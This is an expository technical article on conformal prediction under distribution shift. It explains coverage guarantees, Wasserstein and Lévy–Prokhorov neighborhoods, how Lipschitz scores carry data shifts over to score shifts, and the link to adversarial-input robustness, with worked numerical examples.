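# Conformal prediction under distribution shift with Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods

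## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what does a distribution shift break?

Conformal prediction turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. It works with any model, from a linear regression to a large neural network, and assumes no particular shape for the data distribution. However, the data used to calibrate it must resemble the data it is later applied to. If the two differ, for example because a camera ages or a hospital's patients change, there is a distribution shift, and the set may no longer contain the true answer with 90% probability.

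Several research groups have since built versions of conformal prediction that keep the guarantee for every test distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. One way to measure that distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. In a Wasserstein neighborhood, the mass moves only a bounded distance. In a Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood, a small fraction of it may also move anywhere. This protection requires larger prediction sets, and how much larger depends on the threshold, the number that also sets their size in the ordinary method.

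### From a model to a prediction set

Most users run a variant called split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to fit and calibrate the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier. For each image, the classifier estimates a probability for every label on a fixed list. Nothing below requires these probabilities to be accurate, even approximately.

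1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Set aside a calibration sample: n fresh pairs of an input and its true label, none of which the model saw in training. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 in their example.
3. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the model. Larger is worse. For the classifier, one minus the estimated probability of y will do.
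4. Compute the score of each calibration pair, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, put into the prediction set every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

The threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. The β-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value with at least a share β of the mass at or below it. Here β is 1 − α with a slight upward correction.

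Suppose n = 1000 and α = 0.1. Then 0.9 × 1001 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.83. For a new photograph, the classifier gives probability 0.55 to "fox squirrel", 0.25 to "marmot", 0.12 to "mink" and the remaining 0.08 to other labels. The scores of the three named labels are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.88. The prediction set includes "fox squirrel" and "marmot" but excludes "mink" and every other label, because their estimated probabilities are below 0.17.

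The same method works for numerical predictions. If f(x) is the model's point prediction, a common score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, and the prediction set is the interval that extends from f(x) by the threshold in each direction. This interval has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary where errors are small. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise gives a width that varies with x. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The choice affects the size and shape of the sets but not the guarantee.

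### Why the 901st score

The guarantee assumes that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable data points all have the same distribution but need not be independent.

The guarantee assumes that the thousand calibration pairs and the new pair, with its true label, are exchangeable. The model was not trained on any of these 1001 pairs, so the score is the same fixed function for all of them, and their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new pair's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1001. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when this score is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration score, which means its rank among all 1001 scores is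 at most 901. This happens with probability 901/1001, or about 90.01%.

For general n and α, the same count gives

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The middle quantity is the coverage, and its target is 1 − α. Ties can push the coverage above the upper bound, but the lower bound still holds.

The argument also explains the n + 1 in step 4, since the new point has a rank of its own. Taking the 900th of the thousand scores, the obvious choice, would give coverage of 900/1001, or 89.91%, just below the 90% target. The correction is negligible with a thousand scores but matters with few. For α = 0.1 and n = 9, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. For n = 8, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity and admit every label, which gives perfect coverage but no information.

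The 90% guarantee holds even for a useless model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. The coverage is also marginal, meaning that the probability averages over the draws of both the calibration sample and the test point. Coverage can therefore be 99% on easy images and 60% on hard ones, as long as the overall average is 90%. A particular calibration sample can also produce a threshold that is too low, leaving coverage below 90%. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a stricter form of guarantee in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

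### What a shift does to the coverage

Now suppose the calibration pairs come from a distribution P and the test pairs from a different distribution Q. The pairs are no longer exchangeable, so the rank argument no longer applies. If the test pairs tend to have worse scores, the test score lands in the top hundred ranks more than a tenth of the time.

The size of the damage has a simple expression. Once calibration is over, the threshold is a fixed number q, and the set contains the true label exactly when s(X, Y) ≤ q. Coverage on the shifted data is therefore

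Q(s(X, Y) ≤ q) = F_Q(q),

where F_Q is the cumulative distribution function of the test scores, that is, F_Q(t) is the share of test scores at or below t. Averaging this over the draw of the calibration sample gives the marginal coverage. Without a shift the same formula reads F_P(q), which is about 0.9 in the example, so the loss of coverage is F_P(q) − F_Q(q).

This formula involves only the scores, not the images or their labels. As Correia and Louizos (2025) observe in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, any kind of shift affects the guarantee through the distribution of the scores. A shift can change the inputs drastically without affecting coverage if that distribution stays the same. A shift that makes the task easier lowers the scores and produces more coverage than the user asked for. Since coverage depends only on F_Q(q), the same shift may have little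 effect on coverage at a 90% target but greatly reduce it at a 99% target, whose threshold is further out in the tail.

In experiments, distribution shift tends to lower coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) built 90% intervals around a linear regression, using 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They then resampled the test data so that some kinds of input became more common, while the relation between input and outcome stayed the same. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% on the original test data and 82.2% on the resampled data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used random forests on nine regression datasets, with a 95% target, and reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small shifts often took coverage below the target, sometimes far below.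 Correia and Louizos tested a 90% target on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and measured coverage of about 79% at the mildest severity and 30% at the worst.

The experimenters constructed all three shifts, so the results show that coverage can collapse but give little evidence of how often it does in practice. Cauchois and colleagues cite more telling evidence from Recht and others, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedure. Accuracy still fell below the published figures, by 3 to 15% on one benchmark and by more than 11% on the other. These results measure accuracy rather than coverage, but if careful imitation of a dataset produces a shift, ordinary deployment will too. Long and colleagues list the usual causes: old calibration data, a new environment or population, different sensors, or a language model calibrated on one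 set of prompts and run on another.

The usual laboratory check cannot detect a loss of coverage caused by distribution shift. Developers typically split one dataset at random into calibration and test parts. The random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so test coverage comes out near 90% regardless of how the data in deployment are distributed.

### Covering the worst distribution in a neighborhood

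Cauchois and colleagues propose deciding beforehand which test distributions the coverage guarantee should hold for. The user specifies a neighborhood, also called an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The user then raises the threshold until coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution in the set.

How high is that? A threshold t covers a distribution Q at the target level exactly when t is at least the (1 − α)-quantile of the scores under Q. To cover every Q in the neighborhood, t must be at least as large as all of these quantiles, and the smallest number that satisfies this is their supremum:

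t* = sup { (1 − α)-quantile of the scores under Q : Q in the neighborhood }.

Any threshold below t* leaves at least one distribution in the neighborhood short of its coverage target. Because coverage depends only on the scores, we can search for the worst case over distributions of a single number instead of distributions of images. Computing t* exactly would require knowing the calibration distribution. In practice we have only a sample from it, so the finished methods need a further small correction, like the n + 1 above.

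The resulting guarantee holds if the test distribution lies in the neighborhood. The calibration sample alone does not determine how large the neighborhood should be, so the user has to choose the radius from outside knowledge, such as a sensor's noise specification, or guess. If the radius is too small to include the test distribution, the guarantee does not apply. A large radius makes the prediction sets larger than necessary when there is no shift, and beyond some size the sets become uninformative.

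Two older remedies require different information from a neighborhood, which needs only a bound on the distance. Tibshirani and colleagues reweight the calibration scores by the likelihood ratio of test inputs to calibration inputs. This brought the airfoil coverage back to 90.8%, but it requires knowing or estimating that ratio and assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the threshold after each prediction according to whether the prediction set contained the true label. This achieves the target coverage in the long run under arbitrary shifts but needs a steady supply of true labels, whereas the user of a neighborhood fixes the threshold before seeing any test labels.

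### Two shifts for one camera

The guarantee under shift depends on which distributions the neighborhood includes. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, test their method on two kinds of shift: random noise in every pixel of every test image, and wrong labels on between 1 and 5% of the test images. A few images from another source, such as a different camera, would have much the same effect as the wrong labels.

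In the earlier example, the classifier has a threshold of 0.83. Suppose sensor noise can raise every image's score, but by at most 0.05. (Whether a limit on pixel noise implies such a limit on the scores depends on how steeply the score changes with the image.) Images with clean scores of 0.78 or less are still covered, but the noise may push all those between 0.78 and 0.83 above the threshold. If 870 of the thousand calibration scores are at or below 0.78, coverage can fall to about 87%. Adding 0.05 to the threshold restores the lost coverage.

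Wrong labels behave differently. If a photograph of a heron is labeled "bus", even a good classifier gives "bus" a probability near 0, so the score is close to 1. If 2% of the labels are wrong in this way, coverage falls from 90% to 88% at worst, when all the wrong labels fall on images that the set would otherwise have covered. Adding a small constant to the threshold doesn't fix this, because the bad scores can lie anywhere above it. To guarantee 90% coverage, the user has to assume that those 2% will be missed and cover 92% of the clean images, which moves the threshold about twenty places up the sorted list of calibration scores.

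A real camera is likely to have both problems. With the noise and the wrong labels together, the worst-case coverage in this example is about 85%. A neighborhood that allows only small movements excludes the heron, and one that allows only a small fraction of the data to change excludes the noise, because the noise affects every image.

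## Which shifts do Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods contain?

Whether a neighborhood includes the camera's combination of noise and wrong labels depends on how the distance that defines it measures the movement of probability mass. Total variation measures how much mass moves, and the Wasserstein distances measure how far it moves. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance measures how much mass moves further than a chosen radius, so moves within the radius don't count and all longer moves count equally.

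### Couplings and costs

A coupling of the calibration distribution P and the test distribution Q is a joint distribution of two random points, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ has distribution P and Z₂ has distribution Q. It describes a plan for moving mass from P to Q. If the pair (a, b) has probability 0.2, a fifth of the total mass moves from a to b. In conformal prediction, each point is an input together with its label, written as a list of numbers, and ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the distance between points z₁ and z₂.

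Most pairs of distributions have many couplings. Given a cost for each move, the transport problem is to find the coupling with the lowest average cost. Different costs give different distances. Each minimum below is over all couplings of P and Q.

- **Total variation.** The cost is 1 if a point moves at all and 0 if it stays, so TV(P, Q) = min Prob(Z₁ ≠ Z₂). This equals the more familiar definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.
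- **Lévy–Prokhorov.** The cost is 1 if a point moves more than ε and 0 otherwise, so LP_ε(P, Q) = min Prob(‖Z₁ − Z₂‖ > ε).
- **W∞.** This is the smallest ε for which LP_ε(P, Q) = 0, which makes it the smallest radius within which all the mass of P can move to form Q.
- **W_p, for finite p ≥ 1.** The cost is the p-th power of the distance moved, and W_p(P, Q) is the p-th root of the lowest average cost. W_1 is simply the lowest average distance. As p grows, W_p approaches W∞.

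The Lévy–Prokhorov ball (ε, ρ) around P consists of all distributions Q with LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ. The local radius ε has the units of the data, and the outlier fraction ρ is a unitless share of the probability mass.

Aolaritei and colleagues call LP_ε a pseudo-metric because two different distributions can be at distance zero, but it isn't strictly one, since it also violates the triangle inequality. For example, point masses at 0 and ε are at distance zero, as are those at ε and 2ε, but those at 0 and 2ε are at distance 1. However, if one shift stays within (ε₁, ρ₁) and the next within (ε₂, ρ₂), the two together stay within (ε₁ + ε₂, ρ₁ + ρ₂). A user who has separate limits for an aging lens and a new team of annotators can therefore add them.

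### Five temperatures

Suppose P puts mass 1/5 on each of the temperatures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C. In the test data, the thermometer is slightly off and one reading is badly wrong. The readings become 1.2, 20, 3, 4.3 and 4.9, respectively, and Q puts mass 1/5 on each of these values. The distances depend only on P and Q, not on which reading became which, so we can compute each distance using whichever pairing of the points gives the smallest value. Because each side has five equal masses, we need only consider one-to-one pairings.

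P and Q share only one temperature, 3. The other four fifths of the mass must move, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.8.

*W∞* is 15 degrees. Some mass has to reach 20, and the nearest starting point, 5, is 15 degrees away. Pairing the two lists in ascending order (1 with 1.2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4.3, 4 with 4.9, and 5 with 20) moves every other point by at most 1.3 degrees. The longest move in the actual history was 18 degrees, from 2 to 20.

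*W_1.* On a line, matching points in ascending order also gives the lowest average distance. The moves are 0.2, 1, 1.3, 0.9 and 15, so W_1 = 18.4/5 = 3.68, and the outlier accounts for 3 of that. Higher powers give the outlier more weight, and W_2 is about 6.76.

*Lévy–Prokhorov.* For ε = 0.3, the ascending order is now a poor choice because four of its five moves are longer than 0.3. The pairing from the actual history has only one move longer than 0.3, so LP_0.3 is at most 0.2. It cannot be lower because no calibration point is within 0.3 of 20. The same calculation for other radii gives the following values.

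| Local radius ε | LP_ε(P, Q) | Starting points that move further than ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.1 | 0.8 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.2 | 0.6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 0.4 | 2, 4 |
| 0.3 to just under 15 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 15 and above | 0 | none |

The first row gives the total variation distance, and the radius in the last row is W∞. The useful description of this shift, that all but one fifth of the mass moved by at most 0.3, is between these extremes.

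The outlier fraction of one fifth is large only because the example has so few points. With five hundred readings between 1 and 5 °C, of which one jumps to 20 and the rest drift by up to 0.3, an outlier fraction of 0.002 is enough. W∞ is still at least 15, no matter how rare the bad reading is. Total variation is close to 1 if nearly all the readings drift to values that did not occur before, even if the drift is tiny. With a total-variation ball that large, a 90% prediction set would have to include every label.

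### A small move for everyone, a large move for a few

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that every shift in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball splits into two steps. Q lies in the ball (ε, ρ) around P exactly when there is an intermediate distribution P̃ with

W∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε and TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ.

First, every point moves by at most ε, and then at most a fraction ρ of the mass moves anywhere. In the thermometer example, with ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the first step produces P̃, which puts equal mass on 1.2, 2, 3, 4.3 and 4.9. The second step moves the mass at 2 to the point 20.

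For the first direction of the proof, suppose Q arises from P by these two steps. Then some coupling of P and P̃ never moves a point further than ε, and some coupling of P̃ and Q changes a point with probability at most ρ. Since P̃ appears in both, we can join them by drawing Z̃ from P̃, then Z₁ from the first coupling given Z̃ and Z₂ from the second coupling given Z̃. The gluing lemma of optimal transport guarantees that this works in general. Z₁ is always within ε of Z̃, so if Z₁ and Z₂ are more than ε apart, Z₂ must differ from Z̃, which happens with probability at most ρ. Hence LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

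For the other direction, suppose LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ and take a coupling (Z₁, Z₂) that attains the minimum. Let Z̃ equal Z₂ if Z₂ is within ε of Z₁, and Z₁ otherwise. Then Z̃ is always within ε of Z₁, so its distribution P̃ satisfies W∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε. Z̃ differs from Z₂ only when Z₁ and Z₂ are more than ε apart, which has probability at most ρ, so TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ.

We can take the two steps in either order. LP_ε(P, Q) equals LP_ε(Q, P), so we can apply the same result starting from Q and then reverse the steps, which puts the large moves first and the small ones second.

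The Lévy–Prokhorov ball becomes the total-variation ball of radius ρ when ε = 0, which rules out small moves, and the W∞ ball of radius ε when ρ = 0, which rules out outliers. A method that works for every Lévy–Prokhorov ball therefore covers both neighborhoods.

### Noise and replacements that depend on the data

The same ball has a description in terms of a single random data point. Draw Z₁ from P. Aolaritei and colleagues show that Q lies in the ball exactly when some random point of the following form has distribution Q:

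Z₂ = Z₁ + N if B = 0, and Z₂ = C if B = 1.

Here N is noise with ‖N‖ ≤ ε, B is a switch that equals 1 with probability at most ρ, and C is a replacement with any distribution. N, B and C may all depend on Z₁ and on one another. The ball therefore contains the shifts produced by an adversary who looks at each data point before deciding how to disturb it and whether to replace it.

This freedom matters to different degrees for the noise and the replacements. In the camera example, noise that always raised the score by 0.05 cut coverage to 87%. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each score rises or falls by 0.05, and that 925 of the thousand calibration scores are at or below 0.88. Some scores then rise above the threshold of 0.83 while others fall below it, so coverage is about 89.8%, the average of 87% and 92.5%.

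For replacements, the difference between random and adversarial choice is small. If 2% of the points are replaced at random, coverage is still at least 98% of the original 90%, or 88.2%, compared with the earlier worst case of 88%. In general, an adversary who replaces only covered points can lower coverage more than random replacement can by only ρ times the share of points that were already uncovered, and this share is small at any sensible coverage target.

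Many ordinary shifts fit this description. If a new scanner adds a constant offset of at most ε to every measurement, the shifted distribution stays within the W∞ ball. The outlier fraction ρ covers changes in the mix of patients. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 30 to 35%, while the distribution within each age group stays the same. Moving 5% of the total mass from the younger group to the older one produces the new mix, so ρ = 0.05 is enough, no matter how much the two groups differ. The relation between inputs and labels can also change, whereas reweighting for covariate shift requires it to stay the same. Q can also put mass where P has none, which is one difference from f-divergence balls.

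Covering large changes in the population with the outlier fraction ρ, however, requires large prediction sets. If the share of older patients rises from 30% to 50%, ρ may have to be as high as 0.2, which is too large for a 90% target. Reweighting could handle this shift with much smaller sets if the user knew the new proportions. Knowing them doesn't help with the ball, because it also includes distributions in which the same 20% of the mass has moved somewhere far worse for coverage.

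### From limit theorems to robust decisions

The metric behind these neighborhoods comes from probability theory. Prokhorov (1956), in *Convergence of Random Processes and Limit Theorems in Probability Theory*, introduced it without any reference to couplings. For a set A, let A^ε be the set of all points within ε of A. Prokhorov's distance is then

π(P, Q) = inf { ε > 0 : P(A) ≤ Q(A^ε) + ε for every set A }.

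In words, if we widen any region by ε, the widened region's probability under Q must be at least the original region's probability under P, minus ε. The metric was useful for limit theorems because distributions converge in it exactly when they converge weakly, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges.

Paul Lévy had earlier defined a similar metric for distributions on the real line, which compares only the probabilities of half-lines. The MIT lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) give an example in which the two metrics differ widely. Let P put mass 1/n on each of the even numbers 2, 4, …, 2n, and let Q put mass 1/n on each of the odd numbers 1, 3, …, 2n − 1. Their cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 1/n, so the Lévy distance is 1/n. The Prokhorov distance is 1, because the set of even numbers, widened by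 less than 1, still contains no odd number.

In Prokhorov's definition, ε is both a distance and a probability. For the five temperatures, π = 0.3, because only 0.2 of the mass moves farther than 0.3 degrees, whereas at any smaller radius at least 0.4 moves farther than the radius. If we record the temperatures in tenths of a degree, the distances grow tenfold but the masses stay the same, and π becomes 0.8. This dependence on units does not affect convergence, but it matters to someone who knows that a sensor is accurate to 0.3 degrees and that one label in fifty is wrong, since these are two different facts. The ball (ε, ρ) has a separate parameter for each, and setting ρ = ε recovers Prokhorov's ball.

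Nine years later, Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, used a general theorem about joint distributions to derive an equivalent definition of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance in terms of couplings. In the two-parameter form, a coupling of P and Q with Prob(‖Z₁ − Z₂‖ > ε) ≤ ρ exists exactly when P(A) ≤ Q(A^ε) + ρ for every closed set A. Such a coupling implies the inequality because the probability that Z₁ lies in A while Z₂ is more than ε away from A is at most ρ. Strassen proved the harder converse, that a suitable coupling exists whenever the inequality holds for every closed set.

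The theorem lets us quickly check the table above. Suppose ε = 0.2 and A consists of the temperatures 2 and 4. P gives A mass 0.4, and Q has no mass within 0.2 of either temperature. Every coupling must therefore move at least 0.4 of the mass farther than 0.2, so we don't need to search for a better pairing.

Statisticians then used the metric to describe imperfect data. In 1964 Peter Huber had modeled gross errors as a mixture, where each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability 1 − ρ and from an arbitrary one with probability ρ. In this model the switch B is independent of the data, and there is no small noise. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, pointed out that the Prokhorov distance covers both a small fraction of arbitrary gross errors and small rounding effects. Hampel called an estimator qualitatively robust if its behavior changes only slightly when the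 distribution changes slightly in this metric. The median is usually robust in this sense, but the mean is not, because a single observation can move it by any amount.

Hampel also collected estimates of how common gross errors were. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8 to 12%, and a comparison of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. One industrial dataset of about 3,000 points seemed to have none. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% was normal. With a 90% target, the outlier fraction ρ has to stay below 0.1, so test data like the clinic's would come close to that limit or exceed it. However, these figures are over fifty years old and are a poor guide to modern image data.

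The neighborhoods came to conformal prediction from distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a neighborhood. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006) used Prokhorov's ball, with a single parameter, and solved the problem approximately. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) separated the two parameters and allowed the noise to come from any given bounded set, not only a ball of radius ε. Their problem is the reverse of the camera example, since they observe corrupted data and want to perform well on clean data. They prove that if the noise stays in the given set and the probability of a replacement is below ρ, the possible clean distributions are exactly those at a Lévy–Prokhorov distance below ρ from the corrupted one. The noise, the replacements and the data may depend on each other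 in any way. Aolaritei and colleagues found a different proof of this result, which is the random-variable form above.

Bennouna and Van Parys also calculate the worst expected loss exactly. The adversary takes the fraction ρ of the mass with the lowest losses and moves it to the point with the highest possible loss, then uses the noise to make the remaining losses as large as possible. Suppose the loss is the temperature, which is at most 20 °C, and ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 as before. The adversary moves the reading of 1 to 20 and raises the others to 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, which increases the average from 3 to 7.04.

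As Bennouna and Van Parys note, this is the reverse of the usual strategy in robust statistics, which is to identify outliers and reduce their influence. That strategy needs some assumption about what ordinary data look like, such as a normal distribution or a bounded variance. Without one, a large loss may be a real part of the clean distribution, and ignoring it would be reckless.

When a few points can move anywhere, the worst expected loss depends heavily on the most extreme possible value. If the highest possible temperature is 100 °C instead of 20, the average in the example becomes 23.04, and if there is no upper limit, it is infinite. A quantile is much less sensitive to extreme values. The 60% quantile of the adversary's five readings is 4.3, whether the outlier is at 20, 100 or a million. Conformal prediction uses only a quantile of the scores, so it can allow a few points to move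 anywhere without assuming a limit on how far.

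## How does a shift in the data become a shift in the scores?

In the camera example, we assumed that the noise raises no score by more than 0.05. To derive such a limit from a sensor's noise specification, we need to know how much the score can change for a given change in the input.

The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant. A score is k-Lipschitz if

|s(z₁) − s(z₂)| ≤ k‖z₁ − z₂‖ for all points z₁ and z₂,

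so moving a point by a distance d changes its score by at most kd. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if the score is k-Lipschitz, every distribution in the ball (ε, ρ) around the data distribution P has scores whose distribution lies in the ball (kε, ρ) around the scores of P.

The proof takes a coupling (Z₁, Z₂) of P and a distribution Q in the ball, with Prob(‖Z₁ − Z₂‖ > ε) ≤ ρ. The pair of scores (s(Z₁), s(Z₂)) is then a coupling of the two score distributions. If these scores differ by more than kε, the Lipschitz condition implies that the points are more than ε apart. Hence

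Prob(|s(Z₁) − s(Z₂)| > kε) ≤ Prob(‖Z₁ − Z₂‖ > ε) ≤ ρ.

The constant k converts the local radius from the units of the data to the units of the score. The outlier fraction ρ stays the same because it is a share of the mass. For example, if k = 0.25, noise of size at most 0.2 together with 2% wrong labels gives the score ball (0.05, 0.02), the ball in the camera example. The same coupling shows that the W_1 distance between the score distributions is at most k times that between the data distributions.

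### Why the score ball is too large

The theorem places every data shift in the original ball inside the score ball, but the score ball also contains distributions that no such shift produces. For example, a score of one minus a probability never exceeds 1, but the ball (0.05, 0.02) includes distributions with 2% of their mass at 50. This particular excess is harmless because scores of 1 and 50 both count as misses.

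The excess in the local radius matters more. The Lipschitz constant k is the score's steepest slope anywhere, even where there are no data. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 per unit of input up to an input of 10, and by 1 per unit beyond that, so k = 1. If all calibration inputs lie between 0 and 5 and the noise moves them by at most 1, no score changes by more than 0.1. The theorem's bound on the change is 1, so a threshold that protects against the whole score ball is 0.9 higher than it needs to be.

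This error is always conservative, because a larger neighborhood never requires a lower threshold. The coverage guarantee for the score ball therefore also holds for the data ball, but the prediction sets are larger. The two corrections coincide only in special cases, such as s(z) = kz on the whole real line.

In practice, the excess can be large. Aolaritei and colleagues found the global constant so loose that they chose k = 2 for their experiments without proving that it was a bound.

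### Lipschitz constants of two common scores

Suppose a regression model f is L-Lipschitz, so that its prediction changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. For the absolute error s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, the triangle inequality gives

|s(x₁, y₁) − s(x₂, y₂)| ≤ |y₁ − y₂| + L‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by √(1 + L²) times the Euclidean distance between (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), so k ≤ √(1 + L²), with equality for a linear model. If only the inputs can move, k ≤ L.

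For classification, a common score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p_y, where p_y is the model's estimated probability of the label y. A network computes these probabilities from raw outputs called logits, one per class, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the score with respect to the logits has the entry p_y − 1 for the label y and p_j for every other class j. Its squared length is

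(1 − p_y)² + Σ p_j² ≤ 2(1 − p_y)²,

where the sum runs over the other classes, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. The score therefore changes by at most √2 per unit of change in the logits. If the logits are L-Lipschitz in the input, k ≤ √2·L for input changes.

The slope comes close to √2·L only where the model gives the label almost no probability and gives one other label almost all of it. Where p_y = 0.9, the slope is at most 0.14L. But coverage depends on the images near the threshold, and if the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.1, the slope there can still be 1.27L. Most of the slack therefore probably comes from L.

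The same calculation for the score in the camera example, one minus the probability, gives k ≤ √2·L/4, or about 0.35L. Robustness depends on how large kε is compared with the spread of the scores around the threshold, so the smaller constant alone does not make this score more robust. For example, multiplying any score by ten multiplies k and the threshold by ten but leaves the prediction sets unchanged.

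These bounds for classification hold the label fixed. If a model gives a photograph the probabilities 0.98 for "heron" and 0.0001 for "bus", changing the label from "heron" to "bus" raises the negative log-likelihood from 0.02 to 9.2. There is no natural distance between the two labels, and coding the classes as numbers would make the distance depend on their order in the list. It is better to treat points with different class labels as infinitely far apart. Every changed label then counts toward ρ, and the Lipschitz condition only has to hold between points with the same label. Aolaritei and colleagues likewise set ρ equal to the share of labels they corrupt.

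### Continuity is not enough

A continuous score on a compact data space (closed and bounded, for lists of numbers) does not always satisfy the Lipschitz condition, although Aolaritei and colleagues remark that it does. The function √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its average slope between 0 and h is 1/√h. This slope is 100 for h = 0.0001 and grows without limit as h shrinks. A score could behave this way near zero rainfall if the model uses the square root of rainfall as an input.

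Continuity on a compact set still guarantees a weaker bound. Let ω(ε) be the largest difference in score between any two points at most ε apart. On a compact set, ω(ε) is finite and shrinks to zero with ε, and the proof above works with ω(ε) in place of kε. For √x, ω(ε) = √ε, so the ball (0.01, ρ) maps into the ball (0.1, ρ), and the correction uses a radius ten times as large.

A score has a Lipschitz constant if it is continuously differentiable on a compact, convex set. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, note that most deep networks are Lipschitz, except those based on attention, the mechanism in most language models.

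### The same noise in two norms

The radius ε and the constant k must refer to the same norm. The sup-norm of a change is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If noise changes each value by at most u, the sup-norm of the change is at most u, but the Euclidean norm can reach u√150,528, or about 388u. For uniform random noise between −u and u, the Euclidean norm is typically about 224u.

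A sensor's data sheet probably gives a limit on the noise in each pixel, which is a sup-norm radius. Most known Lipschitz constants of networks are Euclidean, and converting one to the sup-norm can multiply it by 388. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius u is 0.01, and the logits have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1. The negative log-likelihood may then rise by as much as 0.01 × 388 × √2, or about 5.5, which is equivalent to dividing a label's probability by about 240. A threshold that admitted labels with a probability of at least 10% would have to be loosened to admit labels with a probability of 0.04%.

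This calculation assumes that the noise pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction. Random noise rarely does, so the actual change in the score is probably much smaller. But the guarantee has to cover the most harmful noise too.

### Worst-case coverage and adversarial inputs

Research on adversarial examples considers an attacker who sees an input, such as a photograph, and changes it by at most ε to make the model fail. For W∞ balls, protecting against this attacker is the same problem as protecting against a distribution shift. Write

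s̄_ε(z) = sup { s(z′) : ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε }

for the largest score within ε of the point z. For a continuous score and any threshold q, the worst-case coverage is

min { Q(s ≤ q) : W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε } = P(s̄_ε ≤ q).

For every Q in the ball, the coverage Q(s ≤ q) is at least P(s̄_ε ≤ q). This is because some coupling of Z₁ ~ P and Z₂ ~ Q moves no point further than ε, so the score of Z₂ is at most s̄_ε(Z₁). Whenever s̄_ε(Z₁) ≤ q, the prediction set therefore contains the label of Z₂.

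An attacker can also achieve this coverage. If s̄_ε(z) exceeds q, some point within ε of z has a score above q, and the attacker moves z to that point. All other points stay in place, with scores at or below q. The resulting distribution lies in the W∞ ball, and its coverage is exactly P(s̄_ε ≤ q).

In the camera example, the largest score is s(z) + 0.05, and the formula gives the 87% calculated earlier. For any k-Lipschitz score, s̄_ε(z) ≤ s(z) + kε, which gives the propagation theorem's bound again. Unlike that theorem, the formula with s̄_ε has no slack, so a sharper bound on the largest score improves the guarantee.

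Attackers in this literature usually change only the input, which again means treating points with different labels as infinitely far apart. Wrong labels and other outliers must then be handled separately, as a fraction ρ of points that are replaced. Replacing them can lower coverage by at most ρ, so coverage over the whole Lévy–Prokhorov ball is at least P(s̄_ε ≤ q) − ρ. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) lists as a limitation that it does not connect input perturbations to distribution shift. The argument above connects them for W∞ and Lévy–Prokhorov balls.

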